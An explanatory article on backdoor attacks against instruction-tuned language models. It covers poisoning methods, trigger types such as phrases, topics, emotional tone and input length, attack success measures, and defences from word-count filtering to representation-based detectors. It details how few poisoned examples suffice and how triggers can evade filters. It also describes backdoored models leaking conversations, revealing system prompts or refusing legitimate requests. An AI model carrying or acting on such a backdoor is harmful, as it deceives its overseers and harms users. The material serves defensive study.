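# Defences against backdoor attacks on instruction-tuned language models

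## What is a backdoor in an instruction-tuned language model?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. On all other input the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues built a backdoor into an image classifier by putting a small patch on some of its training images and changing those images' labels. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had picked (described in NIST, 2025). Text offers many more places for such a mark than images do, and instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow requests, gives outsiders several ways to insert one.

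### A review classifier with a hidden phrase

A language model first learns to continue text, mostly from the internet. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and desired responses. In one example from *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024), the query contains a product review and the instruction "Determine if the given review is positive or negative", and the response is "positive". After training on many such pairs, the model can classify reviews that were not in the training set.

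Formally, tuning searches for a change Δθ in the model's weights θ that makes the desired responses as probable as possible. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give the objective, which in slightly shortened notation is

minimise over Δθ: −Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where qᵢ is the i-th query and aᵢ its desired response. Nothing in this expression separates good reasons for a response from bad ones. Any feature of the query that helps to predict the response lowers the sum, whether it is a word of praise or an irrelevant phrase that happens to go with "positive".

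An attacker can exploit this indifference to create a backdoor. Suppose that some of the training reviews contain the phrase "tell me seriously" and are always paired with the response "positive". The phrase is the trigger, which activates the backdoor, and answering "positive" whatever the review says is the target behaviour. Each training pair that the attacker has added or altered is a poisoned example. After tuning, the model calls a scathing review negative, but calls the same review positive when the phrase is added at the end. The phrase is inconspicuous because it expresses no sentiment. A trigger can also be a writing style, a topic or a sentence structure.

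In the running example, the attacker could add the phrase to either negative or positive reviews. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds it to negative reviews and changes their response to "positive". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds it to reviews that really are positive and leaves the response unchanged. Every clean-label example is therefore correct, so a human inspector looking for reviews with the wrong response will find none. Clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned examples, because a positive review already contains good evidence for "positive" and the phrase adds little. Raghuram and colleagues used about 5% of the positive reviews for their clean-label attacks, but only 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative reviews for their dirty-label attacks.

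The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, but researchers divide by different numbers, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which set it refers to. In one of Raghuram and colleagues' experiments, 181 poisoned reviews made up 5% of the positive class; they would be 2.5% of a training set with as many negative reviews as positive ones. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) divides by the size of the whole training set. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) divides by the number of clean examples instead, so adding 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones gives a rate of 10% rather than 9.1%.

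### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The test should contain only inputs for which that behaviour would be wrong. If the target behaviour is to label reviews positive, for example, a positive review labelled positive doesn't show that the trigger worked. Successes are easy to count for a classifier, but for a chatbot someone has to decide which responses qualify. Qi and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 grade responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and reported the share that received a 5. Including responses graded 4 would have given the same or a higher rate.

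The attack success rate (ASR) can overstate a backdoor's effect because a model without the backdoor also makes errors. Suppose that a backdoored classifier labels 930 of 1,000 negative reviews positive when each contains the trigger, giving an ASR of 93%. If a clean model, tuned on the same data without the poison, misreads 100 of the same texts, the difference is 93% − 10% = 83 percentage points. This is a lower bound on the backdoor's effect. If the two models err on partly different reviews, the backdoor may have flipped more than 830 answers, but no more than the 900 that the clean model got right.

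Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed this subtraction as a standard measure, called the attack success rate difference, in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. They found that the correction was very large for some published attacks. The figures below come from their tests on film reviews with BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

| Trigger | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Difference (points) |
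|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inserted words | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Poetic style | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |

A clean classifier misclassifies film reviews rewritten as poetry nearly as often as a backdoored one does. Some of the rewritten reviews no longer resemble the training data, and in others the rewriting changed the sentiment, so the "wrong" answer was right. Although the models are dated, the comparison with a clean model is still valid, and it applies to defences too. In the running example, a defence that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to 10% has removed the backdoor's whole measurable effect.

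Ruining a model is an easy way to lower its ASR. For example, a classifier that answers "negative" to everything has an ASR of zero. Researchers therefore also report clean performance, which is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. For classification, *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) defines this as accuracy, the proportion of clean examples classified correctly. Attackers care about clean performance as much as defenders do, because a model that performs badly attracts attention or finds no users.

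Detectors classify inputs or whole models, so they need different metrics. A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or models that it wrongly flags. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) calls this the false rejection rate and pairs it with a false acceptance rate, the share of poisoned cases that the detector misses. When triggers are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If a service handles a million requests a day and ten of them contain a trigger, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% will block about 10,000 harmless requests and catch at most ten poisoned ones.

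### Three attackers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort attackers by what they can access: training data, weights, a shared adapter, or the upload interface of a fine-tuning service. Weights and adapters both come from suppliers, so it is convenient to treat them together.

The most common assumption in the literature is that the attacker contributes training data and can insert or alter examples, but cannot modify the model directly. This is plausible because developers often collect instruction data from crowd workers and open-source volunteers. The contributor's task limits which attacks are possible. A worker who only writes instructions for examples that the company supplies can carry out clean-label poisoning at most, while one who only writes responses can change only the responses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence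 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that attackers have similar opportunities in pretraining and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of responses are used to train the model.

An attacker who acts as a supplier delivers a model or adapter that is already trained. *SpecGuard* (2026) lists third-party fine-tuning, a malicious adapter, a community checkpoint and a model update as routes. An adapter, usually of the kind called LoRA, is a small set of added weights that people train in place of the full model and often share as a separate file. Because the supplier runs the training, no outsider inspects the data and the supplier does not need to keep the poisoning rate low. Some suppliers could edit the weights directly instead of using poisoned examples. The supplier loses control after release. In the setting described by *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using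 Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), whoever downloads the model may change its weights or monitor it in use, and the attacker cannot prevent this. However, the attacker can plan ahead. *Plato's Form* (2026) assumes an attacker capable of an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the company that owns the model trains on them and gives the customer access to the result but not to the weights. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of passes over the data was the only training setting they could change. One reason a customer might plant a backdoor in their own tuned model is to get it past the company's safety tests, if the company runs any before release. A model that misbehaves only when the trigger is present may pass such tests, and Qi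 and colleagues expected backdoors to become a practical obstacle to these audits.

### Three defenders

Defenders rarely know the trigger, and often not the target behaviour either. Their options depend on what they hold.

Someone who holds the training data can try to prevent a backdoor by filtering out suspicious examples or by changing the training so that the model does not learn the association. Raghuram and colleagues count word frequencies in the tuning set to find likely trigger words. If a backdoor is found later, the defender can trace it to the examples that caused it. Since they usually have the trained model too, they can also use all the other defences.

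A defender who has only the weights, typically a person or company that has downloaded a model, can no longer filter the training data but can still inspect the model. One method is trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. Another is comparison with a reference model known to be clean. The defender can also try to repair the model without diagnosing it first, by training it further on clean data, removing suspicious components, or mixing its weights with those of a related clean model. *Plato's Form* describes a hypothetical repair service whose operator does not know the trigger, the target behaviour, or the task in which the backdoor operates. Such repairs often rely on a small set of sample harmful requests and safe answers. Li and colleagues warn that the defence may fail or backfire when those samples do not match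 the attacker's goal.

A defender who can only send queries has to work with text. They can screen inputs for words that fit their context badly, alter an input slightly to see whether the answer stays suspiciously the same, or add correctly answered examples to the prompt to steer the model back towards correct answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) puts people who download models from public repositories such as Hugging Face in this group, on the grounds that they typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals. But downloaders do have the model file, and with more expertise and a reference model they could do more.

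Some defenders have intermediate access. They can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, and the operator of a service can see more. *SpecGuard*, for example, uses logs from speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes words and the main model accepts or rejects them. Logging these decisions requires no extra model calls, but the operator needs a draft model that is free of the backdoor. Li and colleagues observe that methods that need less access are generally easier to deploy but weaker at detection and repair.

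### What a backdoor is not

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round the restrictions on a model's output. The person typing it is the attacker, and it exploits weaknesses the model already has, whereas a backdoor requires earlier tampering with the model. An attack can combine the two. NIST mentions poisoned training data that turns a chosen word into a universal jailbreak, so that anyone who adds the word to a prompt gets past the refusals.

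Prompt injection also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker inserts instructions into the text that the model processes, against the wishes of the developer or the user. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a document or web page that the system fetches while answering. A model with no backdoor is still vulnerable to this, and scanning its weights would reveal nothing wrong. The same is true of false statements planted in pages that an AI search engine retrieves.

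Backdoors are hardest to separate from a general loss of safety training, because the same tuning interfaces produce both. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction, without a trigger. Ordinary, well-meant instruction sets also weakened its refusals, though less. Li and colleagues' tests in 2026 again showed that harmless tuning examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that unusual but non-toxic examples can do as much damage as a deliberate attack. Li and colleagues call this loss of safety "safety alignment drift" when the bad behaviour shows up across ordinary inputs. They class the behaviour as a backdoor if it depends on a specific feature of the input and the model is otherwise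 normal, though one attack can cause both.

A standard set of harmful requests will expose drift, but a backdoored model may pass every test in it. A defence that restores refusals in general may also leave the backdoor's conditional behaviour unchanged. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that misbehave only in certain contexts because of a condition they learned incidentally from their training data. These are not backdoors by the definition used here, because no attacker chose the trigger, but a defender examining the model from outside might be unable to tell the difference.

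### What backdoors can do

Changed sentiment, as in the running case, can do harm when someone bases a decision on it. Liu and colleagues describe financial firms that use language models to digest news for high-frequency trading, where hidden cues could cause bad trades. A backdoor can also insert false content into answers about a chosen subject, or make the model refuse legitimate requests, which a user may mistake for excessive caution. It can also make the model comply with dangerous requests. NIST notes that poisoning can make coding assistants suggest insecure code, and a programmer who accepts a suggestion carries the flaw into other software.

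An attacker who wants dangerous answers can choose a rare trigger, because they will type it themselves. If the aim is to mislead other people, those people must set off the backdoor by accident, and Raghuram and colleagues point out that short, common phrases work better for this.

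## How easily can instruction tuning be poisoned?

Researchers have implanted working backdoors with as few as 17 poisoned examples, and a few hundred are usually plenty. The number needed depends on whether the attacker can change the responses, the kind of trigger, and training settings such as the learning rate. The amount of clean data in the training set matters surprisingly little.

### Poisoning the review classifier

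Raghuram and colleagues ran most of their 2024 tests on FLAN-T5-small, a model that already followed instructions. It has only 80 million parameters, which made it easier to train many variants. They tuned it further on SST2, a set of 6,920 short film reviews, then tested it on other SST2 reviews and on three collections it had not seen in this tuning: full-length film reviews from IMDB, restaurant reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon.

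The clean-label attack used 181 reviews ending with "tell me seriously", and the dirty-label attack used only 17. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of each, alongside the figures for an unpoisoned model.

| Test reviews | No poison | 181 clean-label examples | 17 dirty-label examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews) | 9.87% | 99.23% | 100% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 6.67% | 72.94% | 96.94% |
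| Yelp (restaurants) | 2.97% | 84.97% | 98.20% |
| Amazon (products) | 3.70% | 77.47% | 94.37% |

The attacker poisoned only film reviews, but the backdoor also worked on restaurant and product reviews. Accuracy on clean SST2 data did not reveal the attack, since it was 90.61% for the model with the clean-label backdoor and 90.66% for the unpoisoned model.

The dirty-label attack did better on every collection, with 17 examples instead of 181. In a dirty-label example, words like "boring" contradict the response "positive", so the model learns to rely on the phrase. In another dirty-label test, 20 examples gave an ASR of 100% on all four collections. That test used different tuning data and a different phrase, so the comparison between 17 and 181 examples is fairer.

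Clean-label attacks weaken quickly when the attacker has fewer examples. With the single word "seriously" as the trigger, the ASR on the tuning reviews was 91% when 5% of the positive reviews were poisoned, 50% at 3% and only 10% at 1%. Other trigger words were less effective at 5%, with "honestly" reaching 66% and the out-of-place "xylophone" 81%. Dirty-label poisoning is also less effective with very few examples, and about seven gave an ASR of only around 40%.

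The position of the trigger made a large difference. The ASR on SST2 was 99% with the phrase at the end of the review, 93% at the start, 85% after the tenth word and 64% at a random place. Random placement hardly transferred to the other collections, where the ASR was 13% to 17%. It did worse partly because the phrase often landed in the middle of a sentence. Moving the phrase to the nearest sentence boundary raised the ASR on SST2 from 64% to 97%, though transfer stayed poor. The attack was also weaker when the phrase's position differed between training and use. A model that had learned the phrase at the end responded to it 68% of the time at the start. Synonyms and fragments of the phrase sometimes also work, which complicates the search for triggers.

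Raghuram and colleagues repeated the clean-label attack on FLAN-T5-large, which has 780 million parameters. The attack success rate on SST2 was again above 99%, but on the other three datasets it fell to between 35% and 37%. Two model sizes are too few to show why, but the attack evidently does not always transfer well to other datasets.

### Number or share?

These tests used a tuning set of fixed size, so they cannot show whether the attack's success depended on the share of positive reviews that were poisoned (5%) or the number (181). The difference is important for large models. Poisoning becomes harder as datasets grow if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, but easier if they need a fixed number of examples, because a bigger dataset offers more places to put them.

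Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this first in pretraining, the stage before instruction tuning. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

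They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the ASR, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly but needed more poisoned examples. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trigger made the model answer in German instead of English. The ASR passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

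ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Every additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent 0.9^β, and as the exponent approaches zero the ASR approaches 100%. The dataset size has much less influence. According to the formula, an attacker who wants an ASR of 80% needs only about 17% more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoning rate they need, as a share of the whole dataset, falls by almost 99%. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the curve is a summary of these runs and not a general law.

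The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only if other conditions stay the same. In the German test with 1,000 examples, the number needed for an ASR of 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) fell. The order of the data also matters. On Llama, poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout the data. When they all came first, clean tuning afterwards could almost eliminate the backdoor.

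The experiments also covered only a few simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones, such as a malicious action by an AI agent in a particular situation, need more data. All the fine-tuning attacks changed the responses, so they provide little evidence about clean-label poisoning. In the harmful-request tests, the data contained one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned example. An attacker might have to supply these refusals too, unless the developer's safety data already includes them.

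Clean data probably dilutes the poison so little because it never contradicts the poisoned examples. The trigger in the fine-tuning tests was a string of three Latin-sounding words that ordinary text would almost never contain. A trigger that occurs naturally should be harder to teach, because some clean examples will pair it with a correct response.

### From rare words to topics and conversations

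Early attacks on text models used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers. Models learn these easily, but the strings look out of place, so a filter can find and delete them. A natural phrase such as "tell me seriously" is harder to spot because its words are common and its grammar is correct. A defender can still notice that the phrase appears with one response unusually often.

Attackers can also create a backdoor that requires several trigger words. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on repairing backdoored models, describes an attack that activates only when all the trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt. It reached an attack success rate of 100% on Llama-7B with 3% of the training data poisoned. Testing suspicious words one at a time will not reveal the backdoor, and users are less likely to trigger it by accident.

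By 2021, researchers had begun using sentence structure and writing style as triggers. The poisoned examples then need not share any words, so there is no string to count, delete or reconstruct. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an emotional tone, such as hostility or impatience. It reports an ASR above 98.25% on four models with about 7 billion parameters each, after poisoning 364 instructions, or 1% of the training examples in its instruction-following test. A clean model would hardly ever give the attacker's chosen response by chance in this test, unlike with the film reviews rewritten as poetry. A frustrated user could also set off an emotional trigger without any help from the attacker.

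If the trigger is a topic, even the style of the prompt can be ordinary. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) introduced an attack that makes the model answer questions on a chosen topic as if the user had added the attacker's instruction to the prompt. One example topic is Joe Biden. A hidden instruction to describe him negatively would slant answers about him without affecting answers on other topics.

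The training data contains neither the hidden instruction nor a description of the topic that activates it. A reviewer sees only ordinary questions with somewhat slanted answers, and would have to notice the slant across many answers. Filtering the input does not help either, because blocking the topic would also block legitimate questions.

Some triggers are spread over a conversation, so checking each message separately misses them. Chen and colleagues describe one attack that needs two subjects, such as banks and robbery, to come up in the same chat. In *The Invitation Trap* (2026), the backdoored assistant recommends a term related to the user's question, and the user activates the backdoor by asking a reasonable question about that term. The term varies with the conversation, so the defender has no fixed list of words to block.

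In speech models, the trigger can be missing from the text, so reading the transcript does not reveal it. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) used a particular person's voice as the trigger, with as little as two minutes of real recordings. The speech recogniser Whisper-medium showed the target behaviour on 90.2% of that person's clips and 1.7% of other speakers' clips. However, the attacker must control the fine-tuning itself, not just contribute data, and further tuning on clean data removed the backdoor.

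### Input length as a trigger

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, receives the position of each token (a word or part of a word) along with the token itself, so that it can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The positions also indicate roughly how long the input is. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used that information as a trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. Their backdoors activate when the input reaches a minimum length, falls within a range of lengths or has an exact length, regardless of its content.

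The researchers, from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, tested four open-weight models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. On a news classification task, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 96% for all three conditions. With 90 poisoned examples, it averaged 91.43%. Because there are four possible topics, a clean model already gives the target answer to about a quarter of such inputs, so the backdoor probably raised the rate by about 66 percentage points.

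Wen and colleagues checked that the model was responding to length and not wording by changing only the position numbers in short texts, so that the tokens seemed further apart. At normal spacing, the model gave the target answer for 24% of the texts, about what the topic's natural frequency would produce. This rose to 82% at double spacing and 100% at triple spacing.

Long inputs occur in ordinary data, so clean examples can contradict this trigger. When the researchers raised the number of correctly answered examples that met the length condition from 20 to 100, the ASR of the exact-length trigger dropped from 97% to 78%. The ASR of the minimum-length trigger dropped only from 98% to 95%.

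A conversation grows with every message, so a length trigger can activate without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues simulated a harmless user chatting with a model trained to output a command to email the conversation to an outside address once the chat was long enough. The model did this in 1 of 100 trials below 500 tokens and in 37% of 46 trials between 500 and 700 tokens. Above 700 tokens, it produced a command containing the conversation in 75% of 32 trials.

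With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The researchers also counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched, so the figure does not show that the model copied whole conversations. The test also did not assume that a system would carry out every command the model wrote. Wen and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

They also tested whether a backdoor would survive further tuning on an unrelated task. They took a model that revealed its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) when given long inputs, and tuned it on clean news classification data. The ASR fell to about 40%. The model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so a company checking only accuracy would not have detected the backdoor.

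Wen and colleagues then tried three existing defences:

- ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable. Even at its most aggressive setting the ASR stayed at 90.5%, and the small drop came from the deletions making some inputs too short to activate the backdoor.
- BAIT searches a model for outputs that it is suspiciously ready to produce. It flagged none of the backdoored models, though it raised no false alarms on clean ones either.
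- STRIP mixes an input with other texts and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously stable. The mixing added about 60 tokens, so it exposed a backdoor with a 90-token minimum when the original input was long enough for the mixture to pass 90, but gave almost no signal for inputs of 25 to 34 tokens.

Length triggers thus leave the defender no suspicious text to find. A defender can still detect them by sending requests with the same meaning at different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour, as Wen and colleagues suggest, but must first think to check length.

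### Demonstrations and real attacks

None of these studies documents an outsider's attack on a deployed model. Wen and colleagues used open-weight models and public datasets and tested no commercial systems. Help Net Security's news report on their work, *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, presents stolen system prompts and leaked customer data as business risks, but both are extrapolations from laboratory tests.

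The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments are closer to real-world conditions, because a commercial tuning service accepted poisoned examples and returned a backdoored model. But Souly and colleagues were the customers, and only their own tuned version had the backdoor. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they had not shown that a backdoor would survive the realistic training that follows pretraining.

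An outside attacker would also need to get the poison into someone else's data. For pretraining, Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, or more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter tests. For fine-tuning, an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write examples, but Souly and colleagues say the feasibility of this is less studied.

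Bad output from a deployed system is weak evidence of an attack. Raghuram and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a backdoor could have caused the errors that led Google to withdraw some of its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. They offer no evidence for this, and unreliable web pages can cause the same kind of error in a model with no backdoor. To confirm an attack, investigators would need to find what triggers the behaviour and trace it to data or weights that someone deliberately altered. A lack of confirmed cases would also be weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because operators have little reason to investigate a backdoored model that passes its tests.

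## Can poisoned examples be kept out of the training data?

Defenders can keep some poisoned examples out of the training data. A defender who holds the data has a good chance of finding a trigger if the same words appear in many examples that have the same response. Triggers that occur only a few times, or that have no fixed wording, are much harder to filter out. The defender can also limit how much the model can learn from the data, and control who can change the data and the finished weights.

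### Counting words

Raghuram and colleagues search for triggers among the words that appear unusually often with one response. They tested this defence on their film-review classifier, with the word "seriously" added to 5% of the positive reviews.

The defender first discards very common words such as "and" and "are". For each remaining word w, they estimate P(w | y = c), the share of the words in class c that are w. The classes here are "positive" and "negative". If y_t is the class that the attacker may be targeting, the word's score is the log-likelihood ratio

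LLR(w; y_t) = log [P(w | y = y_t) / P(w | y ≠ y_t)]

A word that is equally common in both classes scores zero, and a word that is much more common in the target class gets a high score. "Seriously" occurred 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. After adjusting for the different amounts of text in the two classes, it was about 15 times as common in the positive reviews, so its score was 2.71, the natural logarithm of 15. The next highest score was 2.34, for "powerful".

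The defender then inserts each high-scoring word into the negative reviews, just before the instruction, and counts how many answers flip to "positive". The table gives the results for five of the ten highest-scoring words.

| Word | Times in positive reviews | Times in negative reviews | LLR | Negative reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 90.91% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54.19% |
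| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.27% |
| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 39.55% |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 46.98% |

Both steps are necessary. "Powerful" never occurred in a negative review, so the defender must replace the zero with a small constant to keep the word's ratio finite. A smaller constant would have ranked "powerful" and "solid" above "seriously", so the score is better for producing a shortlist than for picking out the trigger.

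The insertion test also has a weakness, because words of praise flip answers without any backdoor. When Raghuram and colleagues poisoned only 3% of the positive reviews, the trigger "seriously" flipped about 50% of the negative ones, fewer than "powerful" did in the table. A person reading the list could still tell the trigger from the praise, because "seriously", unlike praise, is not a legitimate reason to call a review positive. In an unpoisoned model, it flipped only 0.12% of the reviews.

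The defender does not know the target class, so they have to repeat the search for each class. When "negative" was the suspected target, none of the high-scoring words flipped many answers, so the method raised no false alarm. However, a single dataset is not enough to establish a false positive rate.

### Phrases, synonyms and changed responses

A search for single words can miss longer triggers. In the earlier attack with "tell me seriously", the whole phrase flipped 99% of negative SST2 reviews, but "seriously" alone flipped only 21%. Testing combinations quickly requires much more computation, since a shortlist of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Raghuram and colleagues suggest counting two-word and three-word sequences from the start. They did not test this, and it would work only if the defender kept common words such as "me".

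Dirty-label poisoning leaves fewer occurrences of the trigger word to count. With 17 negative reviews relabelled as positive, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 95%, but "seriously" ranked 639th among the suspicious words. When the poisoning rate was doubled to 1% of the negative reviews, it ranked 149th. The defender can still find the word by lowering the threshold and inserting several hundred candidates into reviews. Testing each candidate on a sample of a hundred reviews could save time, and would be enough to distinguish a word that flips 95% of them from one that flips 50%.

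Dirty-label examples are also vulnerable to detection because their responses are wrong. A defender could label all the reviews with a separate model and inspect every review where the two labels differ. But if that model were 91% accurate, it would mislabel more than 600 correctly labelled reviews in a set of 6,920, and the defender would have to check all of these as well to find 17 poisoned ones.

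An attacker can also divide the poison among synonyms. Instead of adding "seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews, they could add each of "seriously", "honestly" and "earnestly" to 1.67%. Raghuram and colleagues did not run this attack, but they argue that a lower threshold would catch all three words, based on the score of a single trigger at a poisoning rate of 1%. The attacker would need to choose the synonyms carefully. A model trained on "tell me seriously" responded to "tell me earnestly" 97% of the time and to "tell me solemnly" only 16% of the time.

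The formula also requires outputs that fall into classes, as a sentiment classifier's do, but a chatbot can give endlessly many responses. The defender can sort these into classes, such as answers and refusals, and look for words associated with refusals. This would miss a trigger that makes the model insert a false claim into otherwise ordinary answers, unless the defender had thought to look for that claim.

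Counting also cannot find a trigger with no characteristic wording, such as an emotional tone or a minimum length. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a trigger of this kind for coding models, which makes a model behave differently depending on which codebase a file comes from. The security company also cites a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 planted a backdoor in a code model. A filter that wrongly flagged 5% of that dataset would produce about 22,500 false alarms, far too many for anyone to read.

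### How the model responds to each example

Other filters use an example's effect on the model instead of its words. One signal is the training loss, −log p(a | q), which is high when the model assigns the desired response a a low probability. A dirty-label example starts with a high loss because its response contradicts the text, and the loss falls once the model has learned the trigger. The defender can remove examples whose loss follows this unusual pattern. Clean-label examples are harder to catch this way because their responses are likely from the beginning, as in any other easy example. With free-text responses, an odd loss may also come from an unusual question or a long answer.

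The defender can also compare gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. Poisoned examples all contain the same association, so their gradients should be similar, and the defender can look for a small, tight cluster. This method doesn't need classes, so it suits free text. But a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has trainable weights, so the defender has to compress it or use only part of the model. Harmless repetition, such as a standard refusal, can also produce a cluster.

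A defender can also examine internal representations, the numbers that a model's layers compute for an input. Backdoor Keyword Identification, a method from 2020, measures how much each word changes the internal state of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. It deletes the training examples that contain the most influential words, and the defender then retrains the model. Raghuram and colleagues point out that the method deletes examples even from a clean dataset, since some words are legitimately influential.

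In 2026, Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, built a more precise detector for transformers. They noticed that clean and triggered inputs are mixed together in a model's first layers but form separate clusters in deeper ones. Their detector measures how far an input lies from the clean examples with the Mahalanobis distance,

M(x) = √[(f(x) − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − c)]

where f(x) is the input's representation in a given layer, c the average for clean examples and Σ their covariance, which describes how they vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which clean examples hardly differ. The researchers used the three layers that best separated the classes. They combined this distance with a second score, which is high when the representation changes mostly in one direction from layer to layer, as they expected a trigger to make it do. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag about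 5% of clean inputs.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on four attacks, four models and three classification datasets. On average, it missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. The best earlier method in the comparison missed 32.5% of triggered inputs. The detector's results varied widely by model and trigger. On SST2, it caught every input with a rare-word trigger when the model was BERT but missed 32% when the model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama. With BERT, it missed 44% of inputs whose trigger was a sentence structure.

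These results concern inputs to a finished model, and Hu and colleagues assume that the original training data is unavailable. They also poisoned 20% of the training set, which may leave clearer traces than a handful of examples would. All the tasks were classification, so the tests provide no direct evidence about free-text instruction data.

The detector would still be useful if its error rates were similar on training data. On SST2, it missed 10% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean ones. At those rates, it would remove about 15 of the 17 poisoned reviews in a set of 6,920, along with about 465 clean ones. Losing 7% of the clean data matters much less than blocking 7% of users' requests, and the two remaining poisoned reviews would probably have little effect.

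Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data, so a filter has to be judged by how many it lets through. On a large dataset, even a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned examples may leave enough for a backdoor. An attacker who expected such a filter could add ten times as many poisoned examples.

### Limiting what the model can learn

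A defender can make poisoned examples harder to learn instead of trying to find them. According to Raghuram and colleagues, Wan and colleagues tried two simple ways of doing this in 2023: stopping training early and using a smaller model. Both can also reduce performance on clean inputs. A more recent proposal is to train a low-rank adapter rather than the full model.

The proposal comes from a study of the ProAttack attack, led by Zhao Shuai of Nanyang Technological University. Help Net Security reported the study in March 2026 in *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*. ProAttack uses the prompt as the trigger. The attacker gives one prompt to some training examples in the target class and a different prompt to all other examples. The attack is clean-label, and both prompts read naturally. It reached an ASR of nearly 100% on several text classification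 datasets, in some cases with as few as six poisoned examples. It also worked on a model that summarised radiology reports.

Zhao suggests that such a prompt could spread through shared templates, which people often copy. Four defences, including ONION, reduced the attack success rate on some datasets but not consistently on all of them, and some of the defences also lowered accuracy on clean data. Counting words might reveal the prompt, because it repeats and occurs with only one class, but six occurrences would be easy to overlook.

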